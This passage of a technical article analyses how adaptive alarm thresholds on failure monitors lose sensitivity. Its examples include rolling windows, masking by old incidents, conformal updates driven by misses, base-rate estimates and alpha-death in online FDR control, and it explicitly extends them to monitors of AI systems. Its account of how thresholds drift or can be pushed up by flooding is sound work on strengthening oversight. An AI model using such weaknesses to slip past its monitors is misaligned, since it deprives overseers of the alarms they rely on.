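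Siffer and colleagues call their streaming version SPOT. After the initial calculation, it compares each new score with the current threshold, z. If the score is above z, SPOT raises an alarm and leaves the score out of all later calculations. If the score lies between t and z, SPOT adds it to the excesses, refits the distribution and recomputes z. If the score is below t, SPOT only increases n.

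SPOT recomputes z only when a new excess arrives, so the threshold would stay at 28.9 throughout the 90,000 calm observations instead of falling to 18.2. If a failure scoring 20 then ended the calm, SPOT would raise no alarm and would store the score as an ordinary excess. Only then would the threshold drop to around 18. Siffer and colleagues mention that an operator could instead update the threshold at fixed intervals. This would let it fall during the calm.

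In their main test, Siffer and colleagues calibrated SPOT on 1,000 values from one day of internet traffic in August 2012 and ran it on the next day's traffic. It caught 86% of the attacks, with false alarms on less than 4% of harmless traffic. That is a good result for a method with one main setting, but the test was too short to show how months of calm would affect the threshold.

### What happens when old extremes leave the data

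SPOT assumes that the distribution of scores never changes. For data whose average level moves, Siffer and colleagues designed DSPOT, which subtracts a moving average of the last d scores that raised no alarm, then applies SPOT to the differences. They tested it on a satellite's 1995 measurements of the magnetic field, with 2,000 values for calibration and 15,801 for the run. For about the first 8,000 minutes, the peaks tended to lie above the trend. After that they tended to lie below it, but the upper threshold stayed higher than Siffer and colleagues expected, because DSPOT keeps every excess it has recorded.

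They propose keeping only the most recent excesses. When the largest old ones drop out, the fitted tail usually becomes lighter and the threshold falls. In the worked example with n = 10,000, reducing γ from 0.2 to 0 while leaving everything else unchanged would lower the threshold from 28.9 to 20.6. With γ at −0.2, the threshold would be 16.5, and the fitted distribution would give any score above 20 a probability of zero. Discarding old excesses therefore makes this monitor more sensitive too, and when harmless extreme scores return, the fitted distribution gives them a probability near zero.

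An operator who drops old excesses also has to restart the count n so that it covers only the period the remaining excesses came from. Otherwise N stays at 200 while n keeps growing. In the example, the threshold would fall to t = 10 after two million observations, even if the scores had not changed.

Fitting a tail still requires rare data. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the method can in principle reach false-alarm rates below one divided by the number of calibration scores, but its experiments cover only rates of 1% and 0.1%. *FourStat* (2026) describes a different version that fits a distribution to the highest score in each block of time. This version also needs blocks that contain some extreme scores, and the highest scores in a long quiet period are only mild.

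### Slow deterioration and excluded alarms

An operator also has to decide which scores count as normal. If every score enters the window, the threshold can rise along with a slow deterioration, so the monitor fails to detect it. Suppose the monitor uses a seven-day window with k = 4, and the average score starts at zero and rises steadily by four units a week, where one unit is the standard deviation of the ordinary noise. The window's mean lags only two units behind the newest scores, and the trend itself increases the window's standard deviation from 1 to about 1.53. After ten weeks, the average score is 40, ten times the original threshold, but the threshold has risen to about 44. The monitor raises no alarms during this time except an occasional false one.

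Once a steady rise fills the whole window, the latest point on the trend is at most √3, or 1.73, standard deviations above the window's mean, however steep the rise. A steep rise would still trigger alarms before it filled the window, but a gentle one might never do so. DSPOT has the same weakness because its moving average follows the trend. This form of complacency requires no reaction from staff, since a failure that would once have raised an alarm now looks ordinary.

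In its documentation for Azure Monitor, which monitors cloud services, Microsoft recommends these thresholds for significant deviations and warns that slow changes in behaviour "probably won't trigger an alert". AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* describes a setting for how fast Amazon's CloudWatch monitoring service adapts to lasting changes. AWS says faster adaptation lets the model follow a shifting workload sooner, but makes it more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal.

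Excluding every score that raises an alarm causes the opposite problem. Suppose a harmless software update lifts the average score from 0 to 10 while the threshold is 4. With one score a minute, the monitor raises 1,440 alarms a day. None of those scores enters the window, so the threshold stays at 4 until somebody intervenes. SPOT excludes scores this way, and DSPOT also stops updating its moving average whenever it raises an alarm, so neither could adapt to the new level on its own. Whoever resets the monitor has to judge whether the new level is harmless while the alarms continue.

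When the threshold is a rolling quantile, excluding the scores above it raises the false-alarm rate even if the monitored system stays the same. A threshold at the 99th percentile excludes the top 1% of harmless scores from the next window, so the 99th percentile of what remains is only about the 98th percentile of all harmless scores. If this continues for ten complete windows, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 10%. Staff who raise the threshold to stop this would be compensating for a fault in how the monitor selects its data.

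### How an old incident hides the next one

A severe incident that stays in the window can also make the next one look normal. Suppose a seven-day rolling mean with k = 4 gives a threshold of 4, and an incident then produces scores around 20 for one hour. That hour is only 0.6% of the window, but it raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.8 and the threshold to about 7.5, so a second failure scoring 6 would raise no alarm. This effect, which statisticians call masking, lasts until the incident leaves the window seven days later and the threshold returns to 4 within an hour.

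An exponentially weighted rule with a half-life of 3.5 days would initially set the threshold even higher, at about 8.4. But the incident's weight would shrink continuously, and the threshold would fall below 6 after about five days.

The rolling quantile resists a short incident much better. The same hour would raise a 99th-percentile threshold only from 2.3 to about 2.6, because the threshold depends on how many high scores there are, regardless of their size. This protection is lost once an incident lasts longer than about 101 minutes, which is 1% of seven days. A two-hour incident would fill the entire top 1% and raise the 99th percentile to the incident's own level. With Dynatrace's formula, an identical incident within the next week might then not exceed the threshold, particularly since the software adds a further margin.

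A score can even mask itself if the monitor includes it in the window before testing it. No score can be more than (W − 1)/√W standard deviations above the mean of a window that contains it, so with k = 4 and a window of 17 scores or fewer, the monitor could never raise an alarm, however severe the failure.

Vendors have seen masking in practice. Grafana Labs' talk *Promcon 2024 Practical anomaly detection at scale with PromQL* (2024) describes a threshold built from a one-hour average and a 26-hour standard deviation, and reports that its bands widened sharply when the data contained spikes. The developers smoothed the deviation by averaging hourly values over 26 hours, but the bands then took a long time to settle. Datadog, another monitoring company, shows a similar widening after a half-hour anomaly in its Basic method, which uses a rolling quantile. According to Datadog's *anomaly monitor*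 guide, its other methods are robust to most past anomalies because they use much more history.

Another defence is to replace the mean with a median. Splunk's *A Deep Dive Into Built-In Anomaly Detection* describes a rule for metrics with a weekly cycle, which might compare the average from 9:45 to 10:00 on a Monday with the averages for the same period on the previous four Mondays. Suppose those four averages were 100, 100, 100 and 260, the last because of an incident, and the monitor raises an alarm at 25% above the baseline. If the baseline is the mean, the threshold is 175 and the monitor misses a new incident at 150. If it is the median, the threshold is 125 and the monitor catches it. But if two of the four Mondays had incidents at 260, the median would be 180 and the threshold 225, so the monitor would miss the new incident even with the median.

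Splunk illustrates the difference with a customer's social network, where a sudden drop in messages could mean users were unable to connect. A smaller drop had occurred at about the same time two weeks earlier, but the alert used the median and still worked. Splunk says the alert would have come late or not at all if the earlier drop had influenced the threshold.

Operators can also remove known incidents by hand. AWS's *Create a CloudWatch alarm based on anomaly detection* calls it "critical" to exclude outages, deployments and holidays from the training data. This works only for incidents that somebody noticed. A severe failure that raised no alarm stays in the window as normal data, so masking is most likely to persist after failures the monitor missed.

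### How far back monitoring products look

The products described so far mostly monitor servers and applications, but the same rules can apply to any score, including one from a monitor of an AI system. Their documentation also shows that they usually learn thresholds from a short period of data. AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* says its model trains on up to two weeks of data. LogicMonitor's *enabling dynamic thresholds for datapoints* gives a limit of 15 days. Observe's *Create an anomaly monitor* describes the rolling-mean rule, with a window that the software chooses automatically.

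| Product | Data behind the threshold | Documented detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grafana Labs | 1 hour for the average, 26 hours for the deviation | first version in the 2024 talk |
| Dynatrace | 7 days | recomputed daily |
| Microsoft (Azure Monitor) | 10 days | at least 3 weeks needed to detect weekly patterns |
| AWS (CloudWatch) | up to 2 weeks | retrained as values change |
| Observe | up to 2 weeks | at least five times the period being tested |
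| LogicMonitor | up to 15 days | daily and weekly trends included |
| New Relic | 1 to 4 weeks | recent data weighted more heavily |
| Splunk | 4 previous weeks in its example | customer can change the number |
| Datadog | up to 6 weeks for seasonal methods | Basic method uses little data |

If a severe failure occurs on average once in 100 days, a seven-day window has about a 7% chance of containing one, and a six-week window about 34%. These thresholds therefore usually reflect only ordinary events, unless the operator deliberately keeps older failures in the data. A longer window would also make a slow deterioration easier to notice, because the mean would lag further behind it. But an old incident would stay in a longer window longer and could mask more failures.

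Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022), a notice about Azure Monitor, is the clearest sign that such problems have affected a deployed product. Microsoft said that long service problems could previously affect thresholds for a long time afterwards. It had added a feature that recognises prolonged outages and removes them from the training data, so that the monitor is as sensitive after an outage as before it. The notice and Splunk's customer example are both evidence that masking is a practical problem. Neither documents a failure hidden by a distorted threshold, because the notice does not name one and the alert in Splunk's example worked.

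## Thresholds adjusted by the number of failures seen

A rule can also lower the threshold when the monitor misses a failure and raise it while the monitor misses none. Other rules estimate how common failures are from the record and use that estimate to set the threshold. Under either approach, a quiet period can raise the threshold even if ordinary scores stay the same and staff don't change any settings.

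### How adaptive conformal inference works

The best-known method of this kind comes from forecasting. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, study forecasts that give a range of values, which they call a prediction set. They want the set to miss the true value at a chosen rate, α. The usual approach makes the set just wide enough to have covered a share 1 − α of past outcomes. That width may be wrong if conditions change, so Gibbs and Candès replace the fixed α in the calculation with an adjustable rate, α(t), and correct it after every forecast:

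> α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. In their experiments, α is 10% and γ is 0.005. Each correct forecast therefore adds 0.0005 to α(t), which narrows the next set slightly, and each error subtracts 0.0045, which widens it. The two effects balance when one forecast in ten is wrong.

The method comes with a guarantee about the share of errors after T forecasts:

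> |share of errors − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With these settings and a starting rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 181/T, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts. The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, because the proof relies on how the update behaves at its extremes:

1. If α(t) falls below 0, the prediction set includes every possible value. An error is then impossible, so α(t) rises.
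2. If α(t) exceeds 1, the prediction set is empty. An error is then certain, so α(t) falls.
3. It follows that α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. This is the paper's Lemma 4.1.
4. The total change in α(t) over T steps is γ times the sum of all the differences α − err(t). Because the total change is limited, the average difference must shrink towards zero as T grows.

Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. They show four for which a fixed α clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adjustable version stayed close to its 10% target for all 12.

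### Why the guarantee fails when failures are rare

An operator might apply the same idea to a failure monitor, with misses as the errors:

> τ(t + 1) = τ(t) + η(α − m(t))

Here m(t) is 1 if the monitor missed a failure at step t and 0 otherwise, α is the share of steps on which the operator will tolerate a miss, and η is the step size. This rule directly adapts one that Gibbs and Candès proposed for prediction sets, with a high threshold in place of a narrow set.

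With η = 0.05 and α = 0.01, each step without a miss raises the threshold by 0.0005, and each miss lowers it by 0.0495. A quiet period of 1,000 steps raises it by 0.5, and undoing that takes 11 misses. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold started at 0.5, it reaches 1, so no score can exceed it. At one step a minute, the monitor would stop raising alarms in less than 17 hours.

Lemma 4.1 shows the problem. The threshold still cannot fall too far, because once it is below every possible score, the monitor raises an alarm on everything and cannot miss, so the threshold rises again. But an empty prediction set always produces an error, because there is always a true value for it to miss, whereas a monitor that never raises an alarm makes an error only when a failure occurs. Until then, m(t) stays at 0 and nothing stops the threshold from rising.

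Even the failures that do occur may be too few to reverse the rise. If failures occur on a share π of steps, a monitor that never raises an alarm misses all of them, and its threshold changes by an average of η(α − π) per step. This change is positive whenever failures are rarer than the target miss rate α. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a monitor that misses every failure has a miss on 0.001% of steps, a thousandth of a 1% target. The miss rate therefore can't reach the target, and the rule keeps raising the threshold.

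Only the guarantee's upper limit on misses still holds. The threshold in the example can fall only from 0.5 to about −0.05, so there can be at most αT + 11 misses in T steps. But when failures are rarer than α, this limit is higher than the number of failures the operator can expect, so it offers no protection.

Choosing a much smaller α helps only in the very long run. If the operator sets α at one in a million, which would mean tolerating a tenth of the failures in the example, the threshold rises by only 0.00005 in 1,000 quiet steps. But the limit still allows 11 misses on top of the target, and at one step a minute, 11 failures would take about two years to occur. These are deductions from the lemma, and their practical importance depends on whether anyone runs a monitor this way.

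The rule also requires the operator to know about every miss. Gibbs and Candès assume that the true value becomes known after each forecast, and they list delayed or batched results as an open problem. A missed failure raises no alarm, so the operator can learn of it only from another source, such as a customer complaint. Suppose failures occur on 2% of steps, twice the 1% target, but the operator hears about only 40% of misses. A monitor that never raises an alarm would then have a recorded miss rate of 0.8%, which is below the target, so the threshold would rise without limit.

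*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes the missing condition. In one of its examples, a ride-sharing platform must choose which drivers to ask about a trip and learns only whether the request succeeded. The proof assumes that one option always succeeds (asking every driver) and another always fails (asking none). When the number that controls the choice falls too low, the algorithm asks no one, and the resulting failure raises the number again. A failure monitor can prevent all misses by raising an alarm on everything, but it has no option that guarantees a miss.

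An operator could cap the threshold. Gollapudi and colleagues show that a cap breaks the usual proof, because the controlling number no longer reflects the full running total of past errors. This matters little for a failure monitor, because an upper cap preserves the limit on misses and removes only the guarantee that the miss rate will reach α, which no operator wants.

### Learning from every step

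The original guarantee works for forecasts because every step produces a result. A volatility forecast turns out right or wrong each day, in a calm market as well as a crisis. The prediction sets narrow during a calm year, but not indefinitely, because narrower sets produce more errors, which widen the sets again. They may still be too narrow when turbulence begins, but the forecaster finds out within days.

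A failure monitor can get equally regular feedback from false alarms. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, describe a monitor for robots that learns after each run whether the robot succeeded. It changes its threshold only after successful runs:

> τ(t + 1) = τ(t) + η(f(t) − α)

Here f(t) is 1 if the successful run raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and α is the target false-alarm rate. With their settings of η = 0.05 and α = 10%, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. Quiet steps therefore lower the threshold, whereas they raise it when updates depend on misses. A long series of successes lowers the threshold until about one successful run in ten raises a false alarm.

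The proof's conditions at both extremes also hold, because scores lie between 0 and 1. A threshold below 0 makes a false alarm certain on any successful run, and a threshold above 1 makes one impossible. After N successful runs, the false-alarm rate is within 21/N of its target, or about two percentage points after 1,000 successes. Jadhav and colleagues add that this limit does not apply to detection, since the rule ignores failed runs.

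Jadhav and colleagues point out that updating the threshold after failed runs as well would control the wrong rate, because it would count correct alarms as false ones. The rule would push the share of all runs that raise an alarm toward 10%, so if a third of runs failed, it could catch at most about 30% of the failures over the long term.

This mistake matters most when failures are common. In a quiet period with almost no failed runs, the two versions would behave nearly the same.

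Jadhav and colleagues also update the scores, because no threshold can help a monitor that ranks failures below successes. They replayed 434 recorded runs of real robots and switched the task or the robot's control model without warning. A monitor that had stopped learning gave failing runs a higher peak score than successful ones in only 53.6% of comparisons (chance is 50%). Refitting the last layer of the network after every run raised this to 65.6%.

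This kind of learning could also make the monitor miss failures after a long quiet period. The refit gives older runs less weight, so after a long series of successes, nearly every outcome it fits is a success. It then lowers the scores of any patterns that resemble those runs, including the ordinary-looking parts of a failure. The refit also pulls the layer towards its original version, which limits the effect. Whether a given failure would still raise an alarm depends on whether its score falls faster than the threshold.

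### Versions for controlling machines

Several recent methods apply adaptive conformal inference to machines while they run. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a controller that predicts how safe the next state will be. The controller takes an action only if the predicted safety exceeds a margin, which it calculates from its past prediction errors. Raising an adjustable rate, δ, makes the margin smaller.

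Under the original rule, a harmless prediction error and a crash cause the same correction. Wu and colleagues call this "severity-blindness" and weight each error by its consequences:

> L(t) = e(t) × (1 + βc(t))
>
> δ(t + 1) = δ(t) + γ(α − L(t))

Here e(t) is 1 if the prediction error exceeded the margin, and c(t) is the penalty, between 0 and 1, for leaving the safe region. The operator chooses β. With α at 10%, a harmless error cancels nine calm steps, and if β is 10, the worst possible violation cancels 109.

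They tested the method on four simulated systems for 10,000 steps each. One was MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. With α at 10%, the car left the safe region on 5.98% of steps under the original rule and 1.53% under the new one. The average cost fell by 79%, but performance on the task was about 7% worse. With α at 1%, violations fell from 0.89% of steps to 0.30%.

These tests measure how well a controller recovers from frequent trouble, because Wu and colleagues chose tasks that rewarded leaving the safe region. In a calm stretch, their method shrinks the margin by the same amount per step as the original does. The margin doesn't shrink indefinitely because the controller can compare its prediction with the outcome at every step.

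The same weighting would help a monitor that learns only from misses, but it couldn't prevent the first one. In the earlier example, a severe miss that counted as about ten ordinary ones would undo 1,000 quiet steps at once.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the method to decide when a vehicle should switch from pursuing its task to a safer control policy. A neural network estimates the safety of the next action. One step later, the system makes a second estimate from the new camera image and records an error if the first was too optimistic by more than the current margin. Errors raise the margin, so the vehicle switches sooner.

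In a simulated driving task from Safety Gymnasium, the vehicle spent an average of 140 of 1,000 steps in unsafe states with a fixed switching threshold. With the adaptive threshold, this fell to 36 steps at α = 20% and 20 steps at α = 10%. The vehicle reached an average of 1.16 goals per run with the fixed threshold, 1.20 with the adaptive threshold at α = 20%, and 0.80 at α = 10%. In a simpler simulation with random disturbances to speed and steering, the adaptive threshold reduced unsafe steps only from 3.4 to 2.4 out of about 600.

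In these results, the network itself determines which states count as unsafe and supplies both estimates that the system compares. If it misses a hazard in the same way at both steps, the system records no error. Huriot and colleagues acknowledge that the true state is never revealed in their setting.

Their update also has a mild form of the weakness that affects rare failures. Even when the margin is zero, an error occurs only if the network was too optimistic, so errors may be likely but are not certain. With their settings of α = 20% and a step size of 0.05, each step without an error adds 0.01 to the adjustable rate, and each error subtracts 0.04. If the margin stayed at zero for 500 steps without an error, it would then take 125 errors in a row to cancel the excess before the margin could grow. This does not affect their safety guarantee, because the guarantee only limits how often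 errors occur.

Two variants from 2025 account for the size of each error, but only for forecasting data such as share prices and temperatures. *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds a correction that depends on the distance between the outcome and the edge of the range. In the paper's illustrative version, with α at 10%, an outcome well inside the range can narrow the next range more than three times as fast as under the original rule. The correction also fades for very large errors, so a single anomaly does not distort later forecasts. Both features suit share prices, but a safety monitor would need nearly the opposite.

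*Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (Dupuy, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no error with a number between 0 and 1. A near miss then causes a smaller correction than under the original rule, which makes the forecasts steadier, but even a catastrophic error causes only about the same correction as before.

### Setting the threshold from costs and the base rate

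Instead of correcting the threshold after each result, an operator can estimate the base rate, π, and calculate which threshold would cost least. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio of a score, which is how common that score is among failures divided by how common it is among harmless events. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an event is a failure are π/(1 − π) times its likelihood ratio. An alarm is worthwhile if these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives:

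> alarm when the likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. Harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of failures follow the same distribution shifted up by 3. The likelihood ratio of a score s is then e^(3s − 4.5), and the rule gives these thresholds:

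| Estimated base rate | Alarm threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.04 | 49% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.80 | 21% | 0.007% |
| 0 | infinite | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the estimated base rate of failures from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 cuts the detection rate from about 93% to 49%, although the failures look the same. An estimate of zero switches the monitor off, and an operator who divides recorded failures by events will get zero after any calibration window without a recorded failure. An estimate that starts from a Gamma prior never reaches zero, and a minimum base rate would also keep the monitor on.

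The higher threshold is correct if failures really have become rarer, for example because engineers have removed their main cause. The next table shows the expected loss per million events, counting each false alarm as one unit and each miss as 1,000.

| True base rate | Cost with a threshold of 1.50 | Cost with a threshold of 3.04 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 134,000 | 515,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67,000 | 6,300 |

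If the true rate has fallen to 1 in 100,000, the higher threshold reduces losses by about 61,000 units, because the reduction in false alarms outweighs the greater chance of missing any given failure. If the true rate is still 1 in 1,000, the higher threshold increases losses by 382,000 units. Of these two thresholds, the higher is therefore the better choice only if the operator is at least 86% sure that the rate has fallen.

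A complete record of independent events could easily provide that much confidence. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in 10,000 events is less than 1 in 20,000. The rule is dangerous when the record is incomplete or holds few independent events, because it treats the estimate as the true rate.

This gets worse when the monitor's own alarms are the only record of failures, because a higher threshold then leads to fewer recorded failures, which lowers the estimated base rate and raises the threshold again. In the example, this loop has almost no effect at a true base rate of 1 in 1,000, where the detection rate settles at 93%. At 1 in 100,000, it settles at 35%, compared with 49% without the loop. At 1 in 1,000,000, it eventually falls below 1%, compared with 21%. These figures assume that the operator always has enough data for an exact estimate. With less data, one window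 without an alarm on a real failure would bring the estimate to zero, and the monitor would then record nothing that could correct it.

When failures are rare, the threshold depends almost entirely on the base rate multiplied by the harm a miss would cause. A failure that is 100 times rarer but 100 times more harmful should therefore have the same threshold. An operator who combines all failures into one base rate and one average harm can end up raising the threshold for severe failures when only minor ones have become rarer. Calculating a separate threshold for each kind of failure avoids this, if the monitor can tell them apart.

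### Targets for precision, alert volume and refusals

Many operators have no figure for the cost of a miss, so they choose a target they can measure, such as precision, the share of alarms that are real. With the same normal scores and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a precision of 10% requires a threshold of 2.5, which gives a detection rate of 69%. At 1 in 100,000, it requires a threshold of about 4.3, and the detection rate falls to 10%, compared with 49% under the cost rule.

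In a period without any failures, every alarm is false, so precision is zero at every threshold that produces alarms. An operator who kept raising the threshold until precision reached 10% would never stop. (Statisticians have a more careful version of this target, called false discovery control, for long sequences of tests.)

Operators can also limit alarms to the number their staff can handle. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, give a simple rule. If N events arrive each minute and analysts can examine M of them, the system should raise alarms on the fraction M/N of events that its model rates least likely. They tested the rule on synthetic network traffic with 2,492 detectors, which produced about 1.6 million scores in 337 minutes.

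A conventional cut-off, which flags the least likely 0.3% of events, produced about 14 alerts a minute. To stay within one alert a minute, Bridges and colleagues flagged only the least likely 0.02% or so, which produced 0.64 a minute. Precision rose from 73% to 86%, but the detection rate fell from 7.6% to 0.4%. An operator who looked only at precision and workload would see both improve.

The fall in detection is less serious than it seems, because the figures count individual records and a single attack produces many. Another version, which recalculated the threshold every minute from the volume of traffic, detected only 0.2% of the attack's records but still raised nearly 50 alerts when the attack began. An attack that left only a few records would be much easier to miss. Bridges and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this version by flooding the network with traffic to push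 the threshold high enough to hide their other activity.

A fixed limit on alarms is fairly safe in a quiet period. If failures disappear, the monitor uses all its alarms on harmless events, and the threshold hardly moves. But managers may reduce the limit because the alarms never find anything. Suppose a monitor with the same normal scores sees 10,000 events a day. It detects 75% of failures with a limit of 100 alarms a day, 46% with a limit of 10, and 24% with a limit of one. If traffic grows tenfold and the limit stays at 100, the detection rate also falls from 75% to 46%, even though nobody decided to make the monitor less sensitive.

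A common measure for chatbots is the refusal rate on harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first such classifiers increased this rate by 0.38 percentage points. A later version refused 0.05% of harmless requests during one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop. The newer version has a different design, and Anthropic's account does not suggest that the company retuned a threshold on data from quiet periods.

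These figures measure the burden on people with harmless requests. They do not count misses, because a harmful request that gets through does not affect them. In the example with normal scores, an operator could reduce false alarms from 0.38% to 0.05% by raising the threshold from 2.67 to 3.29, but the detection rate would fall from 63% to 39%. If the operator also improved the scoring model, so that failures scored four standard deviations above harmless events instead of three, the detection rate would rise to 76% and the refusal rate would still be 0.05%.

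## Tests that accumulate evidence over time

A monitor can also add up evidence from many events, so that a run of slightly high scores raises an alarm even though no single score would. These procedures, called sequential tests, are good at detecting lasting changes, such as a worn sensor or a model that has started misbehaving a little in every session. But if the test counts low scores as evidence that nothing is wrong, that evidence can build up during a quiet period, and evidence of a later failure has to outweigh it before the alarm sounds. How long this delays the alarm depends on how the test treats old evidence and how many false alarms the operator will accept.

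### A sum that can fall without limit

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a lasting failure raises the mean to 1. The log-likelihood ratio of a score s, which measures how much better the failure explains it than normal operation does, is then s − 0.5. The simplest sequential test adds these values up:

> L(t) = L(t − 1) + s(t) − 0.5
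>
> raise an alarm when L(t) > 7

The sum falls by an average of 0.5 per harmless step and rises by 0.5 per step once the failure has begun. After 4,000 quiet steps it is about −2,000, so the failure needs about 4,000 steps to bring it back to zero and 14 more to reach the alarm level of 7. At one score a minute, the alarm comes nearly three days after the failure began, instead of about 14 minutes after it. The quiet period causes this delay without changing the scores or the alarm level.

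The sum comes from a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945 to decide whether all the data are normal or all of them are abnormal. 4,000 normal scores are overwhelming evidence that the data are not all abnormal. But the operator of a monitor wants to know whether something changed recently, which is a different question.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a procedure from 1954 that answers the operator's question by never letting the sum fall below zero:

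> C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + s(t) − 0.5)

With the same alarm level, CUSUM's delay is about 14 steps, however long the quiet period was, but it raises more false alarms. The plain sum has less than a 0.1% chance of raising one, even if it runs forever. By a standard approximation, CUSUM raises one about every 7,000 harmless steps, or every five days at one score a minute. Raising the alarm level to about 11.3 would reduce this to one a year and lengthen the delay to about 23 steps, which many operators would gladly accept.

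This form of CUSUM requires knowing the distribution of scores both before and after the change, but an operator rarely knows what scores a failure will produce if it has never happened. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) point out in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that the classical theory generally assumes both distributions are known, and that its guarantees cover only the average time to a false alarm.

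### An allowance that runs out

Another approach tests each event separately but uses the record of earlier alarms to set how strict the next test is. It aims to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, so a target of 10% amounts to a precision of at least 90%. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, were thinking of internet companies that run one website experiment after another. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, applied the approach to monitoring.

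Each event gets a p-value, the probability that a harmless event would score at least as high. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is no larger than an allowance, a(t), so a smaller allowance means a higher alarm threshold. On harmless data, the expected number of false alarms is at most the sum of the allowances. The rule therefore keeps that sum in proportion to the number of alarms:

> (a(1) + a(2) + … + a(t)) / max(1, number of alarms so far) ≤ α

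If α is 10%, the total allowance can reach 1 after ten alarms, but with no alarms it can never exceed 0.1, however long the monitor runs. The allowances must therefore shrink towards zero during a long run without alarms.

The LORD rule (the name stands for "levels based on recent discovery") shows how fast this can happen. It starts with an amount W, often half of α, and spreads it over all future tests with weights γ(1), γ(2), γ(3) and so on, which decrease and add up to one. Each alarm, at times τ₁, τ₂ and so on, earns a new amount, which the rule spreads over later tests in the same way:

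> a(t) = Wγ(t) + (α − W)γ(t − τ₁) + αγ(t − τ₂) + αγ(t − τ₃) + …

The next table uses the default weights that Ramdas and colleagues give, with α at 10% and W at 5%. Harmless scores follow the normal distribution above, and failures score three standard deviations higher. The monitor has raised no alarms so far.

| Test number | Allowance | Alarm threshold | Detection rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.25% | 2.81 | 58% |
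| 100 | 0.0019% | 4.11 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.00018% | 4.63 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.000016% | 5.11 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.0000014% | 5.55 | 0.5% |

Ramdas and colleagues call this "alpha-death". A single alarm at test 10,000 would bring the threshold back to about 2.8 for the next test, but by then, on average, more than 50 failures would go undetected before one scored high enough to raise an alarm. They consider alpha-death reasonable for a fixed batch of experiments, where the error budget has been used up, but a monitor has to keep working.

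These rules also let the user give important tests more weight, which could help with severe failures. But the extra weight reduces how much an alarm adds to the rule's allowance, so later tests are less sensitive. Weighting redistributes the allowance, which still shrinks over time.

### Letting old alarms fade

A burst of real alarms causes the opposite problem. Suppose an attack on a network produces 1,000 correct alarms in a row and then stops. With the same settings, LORD's allowance for the next test is about 2.8%, which lowers the threshold to 1.9. Over the next 1,000 harmless events, the monitor would raise about five false alarms, compared with 0.014 for a monitor that had just been switched on. The false discovery rate over the whole record is still 0.5%, but every alarm since the attack is false. Ramdas and colleagues call this "piggybacking", because the later tests rely on the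 success of the earlier ones.

To address both problems, they multiply the weight of every earlier alarm by a factor δ at each step, both in the error rate they control and in the error allowance that each alarm adds for later tests. With δ = 0.99, an alarm loses half its weight in 69 steps. They simulated 1,000 tests in which most effects were real, followed by 1,000 in which few were. The original rule produced a large spike of false discoveries after the switch. The version with decaying weights removed most of that spike, but it also found fewer of the real effects in the second half.

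Fading alone makes alpha-death worse, since the allowance gained from an alarm decays exponentially. Ramdas and colleagues therefore let the procedure stop testing when its allowance is nearly gone, wait until the faded count of alarms is close to zero, and start again. When they tried this with real effects in 1% of tests, the fading rule without pauses ran out of allowance and found nothing for the rest of the run, while the version with pauses recovered.

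A pause is hard to accept in a safety monitor. In the simulation, the count had to fall below 0.1 before the restart, which takes 229 steps after a single alarm, or nearly four hours at one score a minute. For part of that time the monitor could not raise any alarm. Rebjock and colleagues object to this, and add that nobody has proved that the error rate stays under control after the restart.

They propose a minimum allowance instead:

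> a(t) ≥ α × η × (1 − δ)

The operator chooses the constant η. With α = 10%, δ = 0.99 and η = 1, the allowance never falls below 0.1%. In the example from the table, the threshold would never exceed 3.09 and the detection rate would stay at 46% or more, even after 100,000 quiet tests.

What the operator gives up is the original meaning of the target. The new rule limits the expected value of

> faded false alarms / (faded alarms + η)

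During a quiet period, the monitor raises about one alarm per 1,000 events, all of them false, but this quantity still stays below 10% because η keeps the denominator from approaching zero. An operator who took the 10% to mean that at most one in ten alarms on the screen is false would be badly misled.

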